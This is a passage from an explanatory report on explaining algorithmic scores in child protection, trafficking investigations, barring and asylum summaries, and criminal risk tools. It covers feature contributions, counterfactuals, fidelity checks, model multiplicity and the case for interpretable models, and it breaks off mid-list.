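A *what-if curve*, or individual conditional expectation curve, shows how a prediction changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. For this family, as the number of earlier referrals goes from zero to six, the predicted chances are 10, 14, 20, 27, 35, 45 and 55 percent.

A counterfactual explanation starts from a different result and looks for the smallest change that would produce it:

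find the x′ with the smallest distance from x, such that p(x′) < t

Here x is the actual case, x′ is an altered one and t is a threshold. Suppose the agency gives extra attention to any family with a chance of 30 percent or more. One referral fewer would bring this family down to 27 percent. Other single changes would also bring it below the threshold. The chance would be 29 percent if the family did not receive benefits, and 25 percent if the child were three or older. The "smallest" change depends on how the developers measure distance, and they must also decide which features the search may alter. A parent who disputes a referral can see from the version with one referral fewer that the family would fall below the threshold without it.

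A counterfactual does not show which features mattered most. Of the three features that raised this family's score above the average, benefits contributed the least, yet removing them is enough to bring the score below the threshold.

None of these methods shows what would make a child safer. If the household gave up its benefits, the score would fall to 29 percent and the child would probably be worse off. The weights reflect which families had children removed in the past. Contributions show the effect of a real-world change only under assumptions that, according to Sarpong and Commey, researchers rarely state and real data meet even more rarely. The Larimer screeners wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk, but Zytek and colleagues point out that the model could not provide this information.

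Another option is to show *similar past cases*. The software compares each past case with the new one, feature by feature, and displays the closest matches with their outcomes. A worker can read these histories, but they do not explain why the model produced the score.

### Reading too much into an explanation

| Method | What it gives for the invented family | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Points sheet | 24 points, 16 of them from referrals | How the family compares with others |
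| Small tree | Three or more referrals, child under three | How much each answer counted |
| Contributions | Referrals +1.2, age +0.35, benefits +0.15, no removed sibling −0.09, against the average report | What happens if a feature changes |
| LIME | About nine percentage points per referral near this case | What happens further away |
| Counterfactual | 27% with one referral fewer | Which features mattered most |
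| Similar past cases | What happened to children with similar records | Why the model gave this score |

People tend not to notice what is in the last column. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an imaginary applicant for a higher credit card limit. They saw contributions, a counterfactual and what-if curves, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each, although no single explanation gave enough information to answer all four.

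They generally understood what was displayed, but when it didn't include the answer, they rarely said so and instead worked one out from their own assumptions. Seven of the nine assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four thought the contributions showed how the score would change if a feature increased. Someone who read the last column of the baseline table above that way would conclude that a fifth referral would lower the family's score, when it would raise it to 45 percent.

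Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some participants used a second explanation to confirm what they had misread in the first. The researchers then tested a chatbot that told people when an explanation could not answer their question, said why, and showed them one that could. In an online study with 316 participants, the right answer to some questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who saw only contributions and a short note answered 49 percent of all questions correctly. Those who had practised with the chatbot answered 76 percent correctly, although they could not use it during the test. The participants were lay people thinking about credit, and social workers might read explanations of their own cases more carefully. But Xuan and colleagues cite research that found widespread misuse of such tools among data scientists.

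### What screeners in Larimer County preferred

Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors over about a year. They watched the teams at work, had them try the score on old cases, and then built five screens to go with it. One listed the contribution of each feature to the child's score, calculated with SHAP. A "sandbox" let people change features and see how the score changed. The others showed similar past cases, the overall importance of each feature in the model, and the typical features of past children with a given score.

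The formal study did not include the similar-cases screen. Screeners said that their profession discourages basing decisions on similar earlier cases because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. For instance, if a team investigates a family because a similar child was once removed, and the investigation ends in another removal, the new case will appear to confirm the resemblance. County officials thought that the screen could still help people investigate odd predictions afterwards, so the researchers excluded it only from live decisions.

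Thirteen screeners then used the other four screens on seven case descriptions each, and 12 data and social scientists did the same for comparison. The screeners marked the list of contributions as helpful in 92 percent of their case analyses, the features of past children in 21 percent and the sandbox in 16 percent. Nobody marked the overall importance of features as helpful. Screeners had earlier suggested that general information about the model would be more useful in training than during a decision.

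The list had an advantage because it opened first, but it also suited how the teams already worked. They spent much of each discussion weighing *risk factors* against *protective factors*, and they asked for the contributions in two columns under those headings. More than 400 features was far too many for them, particularly as most had little or no weight, so the final version showed ten unless the user asked for more.

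The borrowed headings could mislead social workers, who use "protective factor" to mean something that helps keep a child safe, such as a trusted adult, while the tool uses it for anything that pulls the score below the baseline. If the comparison group were wrong, four earlier referrals would appear in the protective column.

The study measured opinions, so it could not show whether reasons led to better decisions. Other experiments have tested that. The case descriptions were real but the features shown beside them were synthetic, and one screener complained that the two did not match. Trust also seems to have depended a good deal on whether screeners already agreed with the score. Among those who trusted a score at least moderately, the reason they gave most often was that it matched their own intuition.

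### Features with confusing names

The Colorado model is a weighted sum, one of the simplest kinds of model, but the names of its features still confused people. Screeners saw statements such as "child has siblings: false". They also saw the child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups, and one of these could contribute a lot to the score while another contributed nothing. In the sandbox, users could change a child's age without changing the age group. The researchers rewrote false statements as true ones ("child does not have siblings") and merged the age groups into one item by adding up their contributions.

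Some features made no sense however well they were worded. One screener saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a score considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective". The feature may work as a predictor because of how staff fill in records. An explanation that left it out would make more sense but describe the model less accurately.

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on this project and four others to set out what makes a feature usable in an explanation. People need to be able to read the feature's name, which should be in words they would use themselves. The feature should refer to something real that they can reason about, and they should have some reason to think it is relevant to the outcome. Screeners doubted that features about food aid were relevant, for example. People should also be able to trace a value back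 to the original record and see when the software has filled in a missing one.

The paper suggests combining separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into one total. This shortens the list, but a worker may want to know which kinds of abuse the referrals were for, so a link to them would be useful.

Developers can also choose clearer features before they build the model. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about phone customers and one about smokers. They then compared models built on the five most informative features with models built on five that were both informative and easy to understand. Accuracy was practically the same. When people were asked which of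 two explanations they understood better, they chose the one with clearer features about 65 percent of the time for the phone customer dataset and 72 percent for the smoker dataset. When they rated explanations one at a time on a scale, the difference was not statistically significant.

Nobody tested whether the participants understood the clearer explanations better. Using so few features also made the models less accurate. On the smoking data, a model with all 24 features had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on smokers and on non-smokers) of 83 percent, compared with about 75 percent for both five-feature models. An agency that wants short explanations may do better to keep the larger model and show only the features that contribute most to each score, as the Larimer prototype did.

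### What workers have asked for since

Workers in Allegheny County wanted to see the details behind each factor. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, discussed ten possible additions to the county's tool with 12 call screeners and supervisors. One sketch listed a mother's fourth referral as a factor, and a screener asked, "What is in the report?" The referral could be the fourth call about the same incident, or part of a feud between neighbours who keep reporting each other. Workers also wanted to know how heavily each factor counted, and one supervisor asked this about income and public assistance.

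One screen listed the factors the tool had used beside factors it could not take into account, and six of the eight workers who saw this screen liked it. Workers also expected to use it to justify to their supervisors why they disagreed with the score. A list of excluded factors could have corrected teams in Douglas County, who wrongly assumed that the score covered parents' court records.

All eight participants who saw it liked the idea of removing features and recalculating the score. Their examples included relatives who had died or were no longer in the child's life, and a father who had gone to jail ten years earlier and was now doing well. This goes beyond explanation, because the worker would be correcting the tool. The participants suggested safeguards, such as showing the supervisor both scores and requiring a written reason for the change.

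Opinions were again divided on whether similar past cases would help. Six of nine workers thought they would be at least somewhat useful, partly as support for a recommendation, but a supervisor objected, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Some workers said they would ignore a curve showing the score's uncertainty, or find it confusing. They responded better to a warning that a case was unusual, with the reasons. The workers were reacting to sketches, and might feel differently about a screen they had to use on every call.

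People in different jobs want different reasons for a score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* mentions a clinical therapist who wanted to know the context in which a child's behaviour was getting worse, while caseworkers wanted to know about underlying trauma. If a model has no features for context or trauma, no method of explaining its scores can provide those reasons.

Hospital clinicians have similarly been more interested in the individual case than in the model. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Adde and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months following the development of a tool that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. The clinicians came to trust the tool when they could check its predictions against their own assessments, and did not need a detailed account of how it worked.

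Many people also prefer sentences to charts. In a pilot study in *LLMs for XAI* (2024), 12 participants preferred contributions written as a short narrative and four preferred bar graphs. Clinical experts in *CHiRPE* (2026) gave their highest ratings to a graph of symptoms with a written summary. *Explingo* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model to turn SHAP contributions into text. For the invented family, it might write, "Four earlier referrals, compared with an average of one, raised this score the most." That is easier to understand than +1.2, and it states the baseline. But the language model can misstate a number or add a cause that isn't in the list, so the worker should be able to see the contributions as well.

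## Checking a match or a written summary against the evidence

A match or a summary is easier to check than a forecast about a child. A screener cannot look up whether the forecast is right, but the source of a match or a summary already exists as a photograph, a set of adverts or a file of statements. An explanation can help by taking the reader to the relevant part of that source. Researchers have built several tools that do this for trafficking investigations, where police have more photographs and adverts than they can go through by hand.

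### Which parts of a hotel room matched

Traffickers often photograph victims in hotel rooms. TraffickCam, a search engine used by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), compares such a photograph with a database of hotel rooms. According to Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), the database contains more than three million images, some of them sent in by the public through a phone app. The investigator masks the victim, optionally limits the search to one area, and gets back the most similar rooms.

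The software divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each of the 49 squares with a list of 2,048 numbers. It averages the 49 lists into one and compares that average with the averages for other photographs. Since an average is a sum over squares, the similarity of photographs a and b can be split up again:

similarity(a, b) ∝ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ

Here aᵢ is the list for square i of one photograph and bⱼ is the list for square j of the other. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. A square's share of the match is the sum of all the terms that involve it, much like a feature contribution. A heatmap displays these shares over the photograph.

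Unlike the heatmap, a second display shows which object in one room matched which object in the other. It gives the same colour to squares with similar lists. In one pair of photographs, it correctly coloured the curtains in both rooms red and the floors green. Another pair had a high similarity score but came from different hotels. The display gave the two headboards the same colour, but it also matched the colour of the bed linen in one room to that of the carpet in the other. An investigator who sees that the software has matched bed linen to a carpet has good reason to distrust the result.

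The headboards in that pair really were similar, but no display can show whether many other hotels have the same one. Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues (2021) point out in *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset* that rooms in different hotels often look alike, especially within a chain, while rooms in the same hotel may have little in common. An investigator should therefore look for details a chain would not repeat, such as the view from the window or a repair to the wall. A failed search does not rule a hotel out, particularly because investigators' photographs tend to be low quality and partly obscured.

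In 2019, the system's first result was usually wrong. An earlier version put the correct hotel first in about 8 percent of searches across 50,000 hotels. The improved version did so in about 16 percent, but it was tested on its own training data and would probably have done worse on new photographs. Investigators therefore have to check results further down the list. Stylianou and colleagues warn that investigators may reject the right hotel if the search returns a view of it in which the shared features are hard to see. The displays might prevent that, but the researchers had not yet tested them with investigators.

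TraffickCam also produces a report for other officers. The investigator can add, remove or reorder the matching images in it, which is useful for leaving out obvious mistakes. But a later reviewer would also need the original ranked list to see whether a better match from another hotel had been dropped.

### Adverts with the same wording

InfoShield groups escort adverts that share most of their text. *DeltaShield* (Vajiac, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites research finding that 56 percent of victims have no say in what their adverts contain, and that a pimp controls four to six victims on average. Adverts with the same text but different names may therefore come from one trafficker.

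For two invented adverts, "New in town, Anna, here until Friday" and "New in town, Mia and Lena, here until Sunday", InfoShield would show the template "New in town, \*, here until \*" and highlight the words that fill each gap, or *slot*. An investigator can read one template instead of fifty adverts, and quickly see from the slots how many names appear and when each person is in town.

The software chooses the templates that make this total as small as possible:

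total cost = length of the templates + length of whatever each advert adds to or changes in its template

A template is worth having only if storing the shared words once saves more space than the template takes up. Before this step, the software discards adverts with no near-copies, so it will not group adverts from a trafficker who writes a fresh one each time.

Anyone can open the adverts and confirm that they share the highlighted words, but it is harder to establish why, because massage parlours and spammers also reuse text. Christos Faloutsos, one of InfoShield's developers, said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2021) that shared text was highly likely to mean something suspicious but that this was "not guaranteed". Experts also struggle to judge identical text. In a set of about 10,000 adverts that investigators had labelled by hand, Vajiac and colleagues found that 40 percent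 of the exact duplicates had conflicting labels.

In *T-NET*, Nair, Liu and colleagues try to separate groups of adverts that suggest trafficking from independent sex work and spam. Establishing the truth about one case can take months or years of investigation, so they train their model on rules of thumb from experts and survivors. One rule labels a group as trafficking if it advertises four or more people. An investigator can check that by counting names, but on real adverts the rules gave no answer most of the time, and when they did, they were right 53 percent of the time on average.

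Newer tools link adverts in ways that are harder to check by eye. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) develops models to judge whether the same person wrote two adverts. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) also links adverts by writing style. Such a model can connect adverts that share no phrases, which is its advantage over a template, but the investigator then has no shared phrase to check. According to the 2026 work, several vendors often post from one account and some vendors open several accounts, so a shared account does not establish who is behind an advert either.

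Links of this kind can still be valuable as leads, because a lead only has to be good enough to justify looking. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) reports that its data helped police and charities identify more than 60 potential victims. NCMEC's *Spotlight on AI* (2025) describes a girl who had run away from foster care in Florida. There had been few leads in over two years when analysts using a tool called Spotlight found a possible match with an escort advert. They contacted the police, who found her and arrested her trafficker.

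### Points for massage businesses

Some massage businesses are fronts for commercial sex, and some of those exploit trafficked workers. *Interpretable models for the automated detection of human trafficking* (2022) presents a points sheet and a small decision tree for finding them, built from records of 9,473 businesses in Florida and Texas.

The sheet starts every business at −3. A business gains three points, the most for any feature, if its phone number also appears in adverts for commercial sex, and loses one if Yelp lists it as a spa. A business with only those two features scores −1, which the logistic formula converts to a 27 percent chance. An investigator can look up the phone number in the adverts and find out whether it previously belonged to someone else.

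The 27 percent is much too high for ordinary use. Only 403 of the businesses were labelled suspicious. To give the software more balanced data to learn from, the researchers kept all 403 but only 1,612 of the other 9,070, which raised the suspicious share from about 4 percent to 20. Multiplying the odds by 1,612/9,070 corrects for this and lowers the 27 percent to about 6. The points can stay the same, but an agency would need to print the corrected percentages beside them.

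The labels are also weaker than "illicit" suggests. A business received the label if it had a serious licensing penalty, whatever the violation, or if customers had recently described buying sex there on a review site. The researchers do not claim that every such business is illicit. Even a correct label would not establish trafficking. The researchers cite interviews with 116 massage workers who had provided sexual services, 17 percent of whom had been forced or coerced.

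In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Shomali, Freeman and colleagues (2026) score massage businesses using anonymised phone location data. Steady demand, evening visits, short stays and customers from nearby raise suspicion. An investigator could confirm these patterns by watching the premises, but a lawful business that opens late might show some of them too. Inspecting the highest-scoring tenth of businesses would reach 53 percent of the known illicit ones. But the known ones all advertised on sex sites, and the tool is meant to find businesses that avoid such sites, so the 53 percent does not show how well it does that. Shomali and colleagues also say that they cannot tell trafficking from voluntary sex work.

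### When most flags are false

Trafficking is rare among escort adverts, or "sparsely dispersed", as *Always lurking* puts it. Nobody knows the true share, because so many cases go undetected. Suppose it is 1 percent, and that a tool flags 90 percent of the adverts linked to trafficking and 5 percent of the rest. For 10,000 adverts the results would be:

| | Linked to trafficking | Not linked | Total |
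|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15 percent) are correct, although the tool classifies about 95 percent of all adverts correctly.

Published accuracy figures can hide this. Among the adverts labelled by hand, 85 percent of those InfoShield flagged had a trafficking label, but so did a third of the whole set. InfoShield flagged 51 percent of the adverts with that label, and the published figures imply that it also flagged about 4 percent of the others. If it kept those rates where only 1 percent of adverts involved trafficking, about one in ten of the adverts it flagged would involve trafficking.

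Checking the explanation does not improve these odds much. If an officer opens a flagged advert and confirms that it shares its text with five others, the chance of trafficking is still about 15 percent, because the tool had already taken the shared text into account. The officer needs evidence that the tool did not use. Suppose that police records contain an earlier report of coercion for 60 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones. Keeping only the flags with such a report would leave 54 true flags and about 25 false ones, so more than two thirds would be right, but it would also set aside 36 true cases.

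To prove trafficking of an adult, US prosecutors must show force, fraud or coercion, which none of these tools observes. What an investigator can see in the output is therefore some way from what a court would need:

| Output | What an investigator can check | What could serve as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel match | Whether the fittings in the two rooms agree | Booking records, camera footage, an examination of the room |
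| Advert group | Shared wording, names and phone numbers | Records of who wrote and paid for the adverts, testimony about who controlled the money |
| Massage business score | Phone number, reviews, licensing record | Workers' testimony, accounts, identity documents that an owner had taken |

### Who bears the errors

Many of the 495 false flags would fall on people selling sex independently, and Nair and colleagues call it harmful to conflate them with trafficking victims. A flag may lead to a police visit, which could end in arrest or deportation for someone whose work or immigration status is unlawful, even if the officers came to help. Shomali and colleagues describe traffickers who control undocumented women by making them fear deportation, and a badly handled visit could make that threat more believable.

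Some features also cast more suspicion on some groups than on others. Those considered for the points sheet included whether a business's name fitted an "Asian" theme, and the set given to the software included the proportions of non-white and foreign-born residents in the area. An investigator can confirm such facts quickly, but they are not evidence of how a particular owner treats the staff.

Missed cases also do grave harm, because each of the ten unflagged adverts in the example may belong to someone a trafficker is still exploiting. Raising the threshold would spare some independent workers a visit but leave more victims unfound. Vajiac and colleagues favour fewer false flags, because police cannot pursue every case and have abandoned earlier tools that raised too many false ones. That makes sense if a flag sends officers to someone's door, but an agency can tolerate many more false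 flags if each one only leads an analyst to search for more information.

### A summary of a barring referral

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service uses AI at a similar early stage, to help decide which referrals need further work. In its guidance, the service tells people making a referral to have statements, reports and meeting minutes ready. The Barring Referral AI Summary Tool summarises the key information from these documents in a PDF, with a citation after each point. Caseworkers see the summary when they first open the case.

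According to the government's record of the tool, published in October 2026 and quoted by Illingworth, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month, or 75 each. That is three or four every working day, or about two hours per referral if they do nothing else. Two hours may be enough to read a short file properly, but probably not one of several hundred pages.

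The service tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure. The record lists over-reliance as a risk and proposes training, guidance, mandatory review of the source documents, management oversight and quality checks to address it. Most of these depend on staff finding time to read the source documents, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

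### What citations and grounding checks can catch

Tools like this usually work by *retrieval*: software first searches the documents, then passes only the relevant passages to the language model. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) describes how its document assistant, Redbox, does this. The software cuts each document into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the user's request into a list of numbers, finds the chunks whose lists are closest to it, and gives those chunks to the model to write from. The barring tool uses one model for the search, another to write the text and a third to write captions for images.

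Suppose a referral about a teaching assistant runs to 200 pages. The software cuts it into 400 chunks, and the search passes the 20 that best match "allegations of harm" to a language model. On page 143, the minutes of a staffing meeting mention that a previous school had asked the teaching assistant not to be alone with pupils. The word "allegation" does not appear there. The chunk ranks 31st, so the language model never receives it.

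The summary might also contain an invented sentence, for example that the assistant had admitted hitting a child. A caseworker who clicked on the citation would see the error, because the cited page would contain no such admission. The citation works well as an explanation here because the caseworker can compare the claim directly with the source, even if it doesn't show what led the model to write the sentence.

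No sentence in the summary cites the missing page, so checking the citations would not reveal the omission. The tool's automated checks would not find it either. According to the record, one tests whether each response follows logically from the available evidence, and the other tests whether it stays within the retrieved text. As Illingworth points out, neither tests whether the search retrieved the right text. A summary that left out page 143 could pass both checks, and every citation in it could be correct. A poor caption can have the same effect, for example if the search has only the caption "a child's arm" for a photograph of bruises.

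It helps to measure the two kinds of error separately:

support = statements in the summary that the file backs up / all statements in the summary

coverage = important facts that appear in the summary / all important facts in the file

If a file contains 20 important facts and the summary gives 12 of them accurately and nothing else, support is 100 percent and coverage is 60 percent. A reviewer can measure support by checking the summary's citations. To measure coverage, somebody has to read the whole file and list the important facts, preferably before seeing the summary. Quality checks that start from the summary miss the facts it left out, so they will make the tool look better than it is.

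Cases that caseworkers close at triage need this kind of check most. An invented allegation may still be caught later, because anyone the service is minded to bar sees the information against them and has eight weeks to reply. A referral never reaches that stage if a caseworker closes it because the summary left out its most serious page. If this happened in only 1 percent of referrals, it would affect 12 a month.

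An agency could also give staff a tool that searches the file instead of summarising it. The Ministry of Justice (MoJ) has built one for the long contact logs that probation officers keep on offenders. A search can also miss an entry, but the officer is less likely to mistake a list of results for a complete account.

### How often summaries fail

The UK Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the Home Office checked 203 of these summaries and 45 of them (22 percent) failed. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between about 17 and 28 percent.

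The Home Office has not published the form its staff used to mark the summaries, so a summary marked as a failure could have anything from clumsy wording to a missing account of torture. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview but do not see the summary. Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation that obtained documents about the tool, warns that checking the summaries adds to officials' workload and that errors may add to the court backlog.

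The 22 percent figure does not apply to social work, where the tools, the documents and the standard for a failure are all different. The false warnings of suicidal ideation and the understated needs of women described earlier show what can go wrong in care records, but an agency cannot use them to estimate how many of its own notes are wrong. It would have to compare a sample of notes with the recordings, and keep the recordings long enough to do so.

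Unlike the barring caseworkers, social workers have the advantage of having been at the meeting. A worker who reads the note that afternoon may remember that the mother mentioned a new partner and notice that this is missing from the note. A fortnight and thirty visits later, the same worker may have little to rely on except the note.

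## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

*Fidelity* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. People cannot judge it just by reading the explanation. "Four earlier referrals raised this score" sounds right to a screener whether or not the model gave referrals much weight, because screeners already believe that referrals matter. A caseworker can check a summary against the case file, but the file does not record the reasons for a risk score, so somebody has to test the explanation against the model that produced the score.

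Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the appearance of an explanation can be misleading. They trained one model on breast cancer data to 96 percent accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels, which gave it nothing real to learn. The SHAP contributions for the two models were hard to tell apart.

Four checks can expose a false explanation. They involve running the model many times, so the agency, the developer or an independent tester should do them, rather than a screener during a meeting.

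### Change the features that supposedly mattered

The invented family from earlier has a 35 percent predicted chance of removal, and its list of contributions puts four earlier referrals first. If a tester replaces the four referrals with the average, which is one, and leaves everything else alone, the predicted chance falls to 14 percent. Doing the same with benefits lowers it only to 32 percent. If the list had put benefits first, this check would have shown that it was wrong. The tester should repeat the check on many cases and also change randomly chosen features, because changing the listed features should move the predicted chance more.

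A check that changes one feature at a time can miss features that each produce the same result. Suppose a model gives a high score to any family with three or more referrals or a removed sibling. A family with both will keep its high score if the tester changes only one, although both matter. The tester would have to change both together to see their effect.

### Repeat the explanation

Two families with nearly identical records and the same score should get similar reasons. If the explanation lists referrals first for one family and benefits first for the other, it is unstable. The tester has to check the scores too, because a model can score nearly identical records differently. The invented model treats a child just under three differently from one just over three, so their reasons should differ.

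Some methods can give different explanations when run twice on the same case. SHAP software often fills in unknown features from a random sample of past cases, and a new sample can change the result. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each case, using samples of 100. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important feature 43 percent of the time. On two smaller datasets, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96 percent of runs. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

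A variant that replaces the random sample with a set of typical cases gave more consistent results. But on the large credit dataset, its top three features usually differed from those SHAP gave using all the training cases, so an explanation can be consistent and still wrong. For a weighted sum with a fixed comparison group, the agency can avoid sampling by using the exact formula.

### Compare two methods

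Agencies face a common problem when two explanation methods rank different features first or disagree about whether a feature raised the score. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed said they had come across such conflicts in their daily work. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same person's record and the same 12-feature model. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth.

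When two explanation methods disagree, they may be answering different questions, as SHAP and LIME do, so the disagreement does not prove that either is faulty. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that it does leave practitioners with little evidence about which explanation to trust. The paper proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Comparing the methods would then be less useful as a check, because developers would have trained the model to produce agreement.

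### Try the method on a known model

The invented model is useful because anyone can work out the right answer. For example, the four referrals must contribute +1.20 relative to the average report. If the software returns anything else, somebody has set it up wrongly or it is measuring something different.

A tester can also build a model that ignores benefits. If the method still gives benefits some credit, as the conditional version of Shapley values can, a parent can't rely on it to find out whether the tool counted them. Another good test is to compare the real model's explanations with those of a model trained on random labels, like the one in the breast cancer example. If the two sets look alike, they don't show what the real model learned.

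Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient. A method may work on a sum of four features and fail on a model that combines hundreds of them in complicated ways.

### When the two sides have opposed interests

All this assumes that whoever provides the explanation wants it to be accurate. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, such as bail and sentencing, where the person affected may use the explanation to attack the decision. They argue that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings.

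They argue that a person can only use an explanation to challenge a decision if the explanation is true. They also say that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, only different ways of summarising the calculation. The provider chooses the method, its settings, the comparison group and usually the model itself, so it can pick a defensible explanation that suits its interests. Counterfactuals leave even more choice. On a credit dataset with 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The provider can take advantage of this choice without lying, although people can also deliberately make explanations that hide bias.

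An outside examiner could check the explanations only by running cases through the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing error rates between groups.

This is convincing advice for an examiner looking for discrimination. It is less useful to a parent, who cannot run the model and may only want to know whether the tool counted another family's referral. A list of the inputs would answer that question, and it leaves the agency much less room for choice than a list of reasons. The argument is also weaker for weighted sums, where the main choice left is the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them where the parties have opposing interests.

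Child protection can be cooperative or adversarial, depending on who is reading the explanation. A screener and the agency both want to find children at risk, while a parent may be fighting the agency in court. The same list of contributions may therefore be good enough for the screener but not for the parent.

### Equally accurate models, different reasons

An explanation can pass every check and still depend on an arbitrary choice of model. The choice is arbitrary when many different models predict an outcome about equally well, which is called *model multiplicity*. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model on each of 24 datasets and looked only at cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35 percent of comparisons between two models, their feature rankings differed greatly (a rank correlation below 0.5).

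One of the datasets covers defendants whom courts had scored with COMPAS. Among defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the main reason was prior convictions in a model made of many decision trees and age in a logistic regression. In the case that Thackshanaramana works through in detail, both models ranked these two features highest, but in opposite order, so the models differed less than their main reasons alone suggest. The difference arises partly because trees can capture combinations, such as convictions counting for more in younger people, which the logistic regression's plain weighted sum cannot.

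Each explanation may be true to its own model. The defendant is entitled to hear about the model the court used, but the court should not conclude that age makes this person dangerous when an equally good model would have relied on convictions instead.

Models can also differ in the prediction itself. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies this using data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 features to rate prisoners as low, medium or high risk. Staff use the ratings in their evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole. The predicted outcome is a return to prison under a new sentence within five years.

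Singh and Castillo built 78 different points sheets of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of the people, and two sheets picked at random matched about 91 percent of the time. Most of the differences concerned people close to the threshold. The weights varied a lot between sheets, so two sheets could both rate someone as likely to reoffend, but for different reasons.

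Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the sheets. Castillo (2026) sums up the idea as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk", which follows the criminal law principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Singh and Castillo see the rule as a built-in appeal for prisoners, who rarely have the information they would need to contest a score.

| | Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | Missed, among those who did | Balanced accuracy |
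|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 5% | 84% | 55% |
| CatBoost, a complex model made of many trees | 47% | 12% | 71% |
| One points sheet, chosen for accuracy | 43% | 17% | 70% |
| Lowest score from the 78 sheets | 28% | 31% | 71% |

In the test group, the lowest-score rule would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people than the single sheet, but missed about 75 more who did reoffend. Part of the benefit may have little to do with resolving doubt. Singh and Castillo note that most people do not reoffend, and that their training data left out recently released people who had not reoffended. Under those conditions, almost anything that lowers scores may help, and raising the threshold on a single sheet might have some of the same benefit.

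The rule also means that different people's scores come from different sheets, so a reviewer has to know which sheet produced each score. Singh and Castillo have not yet tested how prison staff would use the scores, and their argument covers only punitive decisions. In child protection, a low score might spare the parents an investigation but leave the child in danger, so it is not obvious who should get the benefit of the doubt.

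### The case for interpretable models

A points sheet largely avoids the problem of fidelity, because the sheet is both the model and the explanation. Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* that criminal courts should normally insist on such models, which they call glass boxes.

The premise that criminal justice records are full of errors is hard to dispute. In one case that reached the US Supreme Court, police arrested a man on a warrant that was no longer valid, because nobody had updated the database.

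They then argue that lawyers and judges cannot find such errors unless they can see what information a model used and how it combined it. One example is a New Mexico sheet that scores the risk of new criminal activity out of 13. It gives three points for a charge that was pending at the time of the offence, two for being 22 or younger, and none for the current offence, which judges might have expected to count heavily. A defence lawyer who knows that the pending charge belongs to someone else could spot the mistake from a list of inputs alone, even if nobody could follow the model. The sheet also shows the lawyer that the mistake added three points to the score.

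In their view, post-hoc explanations are no substitute, because they can be wrong, often conflict, and tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where people need them most. Research on disagreement between explanations supports this view for complicated models, but much less for weighted sums.

Garrett and Rudin's most disputed premise is that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. They limit this claim to tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and accept that neural networks are best for images, sound and text. In one of their examples, a rule predicts rearrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes, any man aged 18 to 20, and anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. The rule was as accurate as COMPAS, which can use up to 137 inputs. They cite a theory that may explain such results. When an outcome depends heavily on chance,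 many models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) takes the opposing view that simpler models tend to be less accurate, particularly on complex tasks. The evidence is mixed:

- In Thackshanaramana's study, logistic regression had an average accuracy of 79 percent across the 24 datasets, compared with 82 to 83 percent for the tree-based models.
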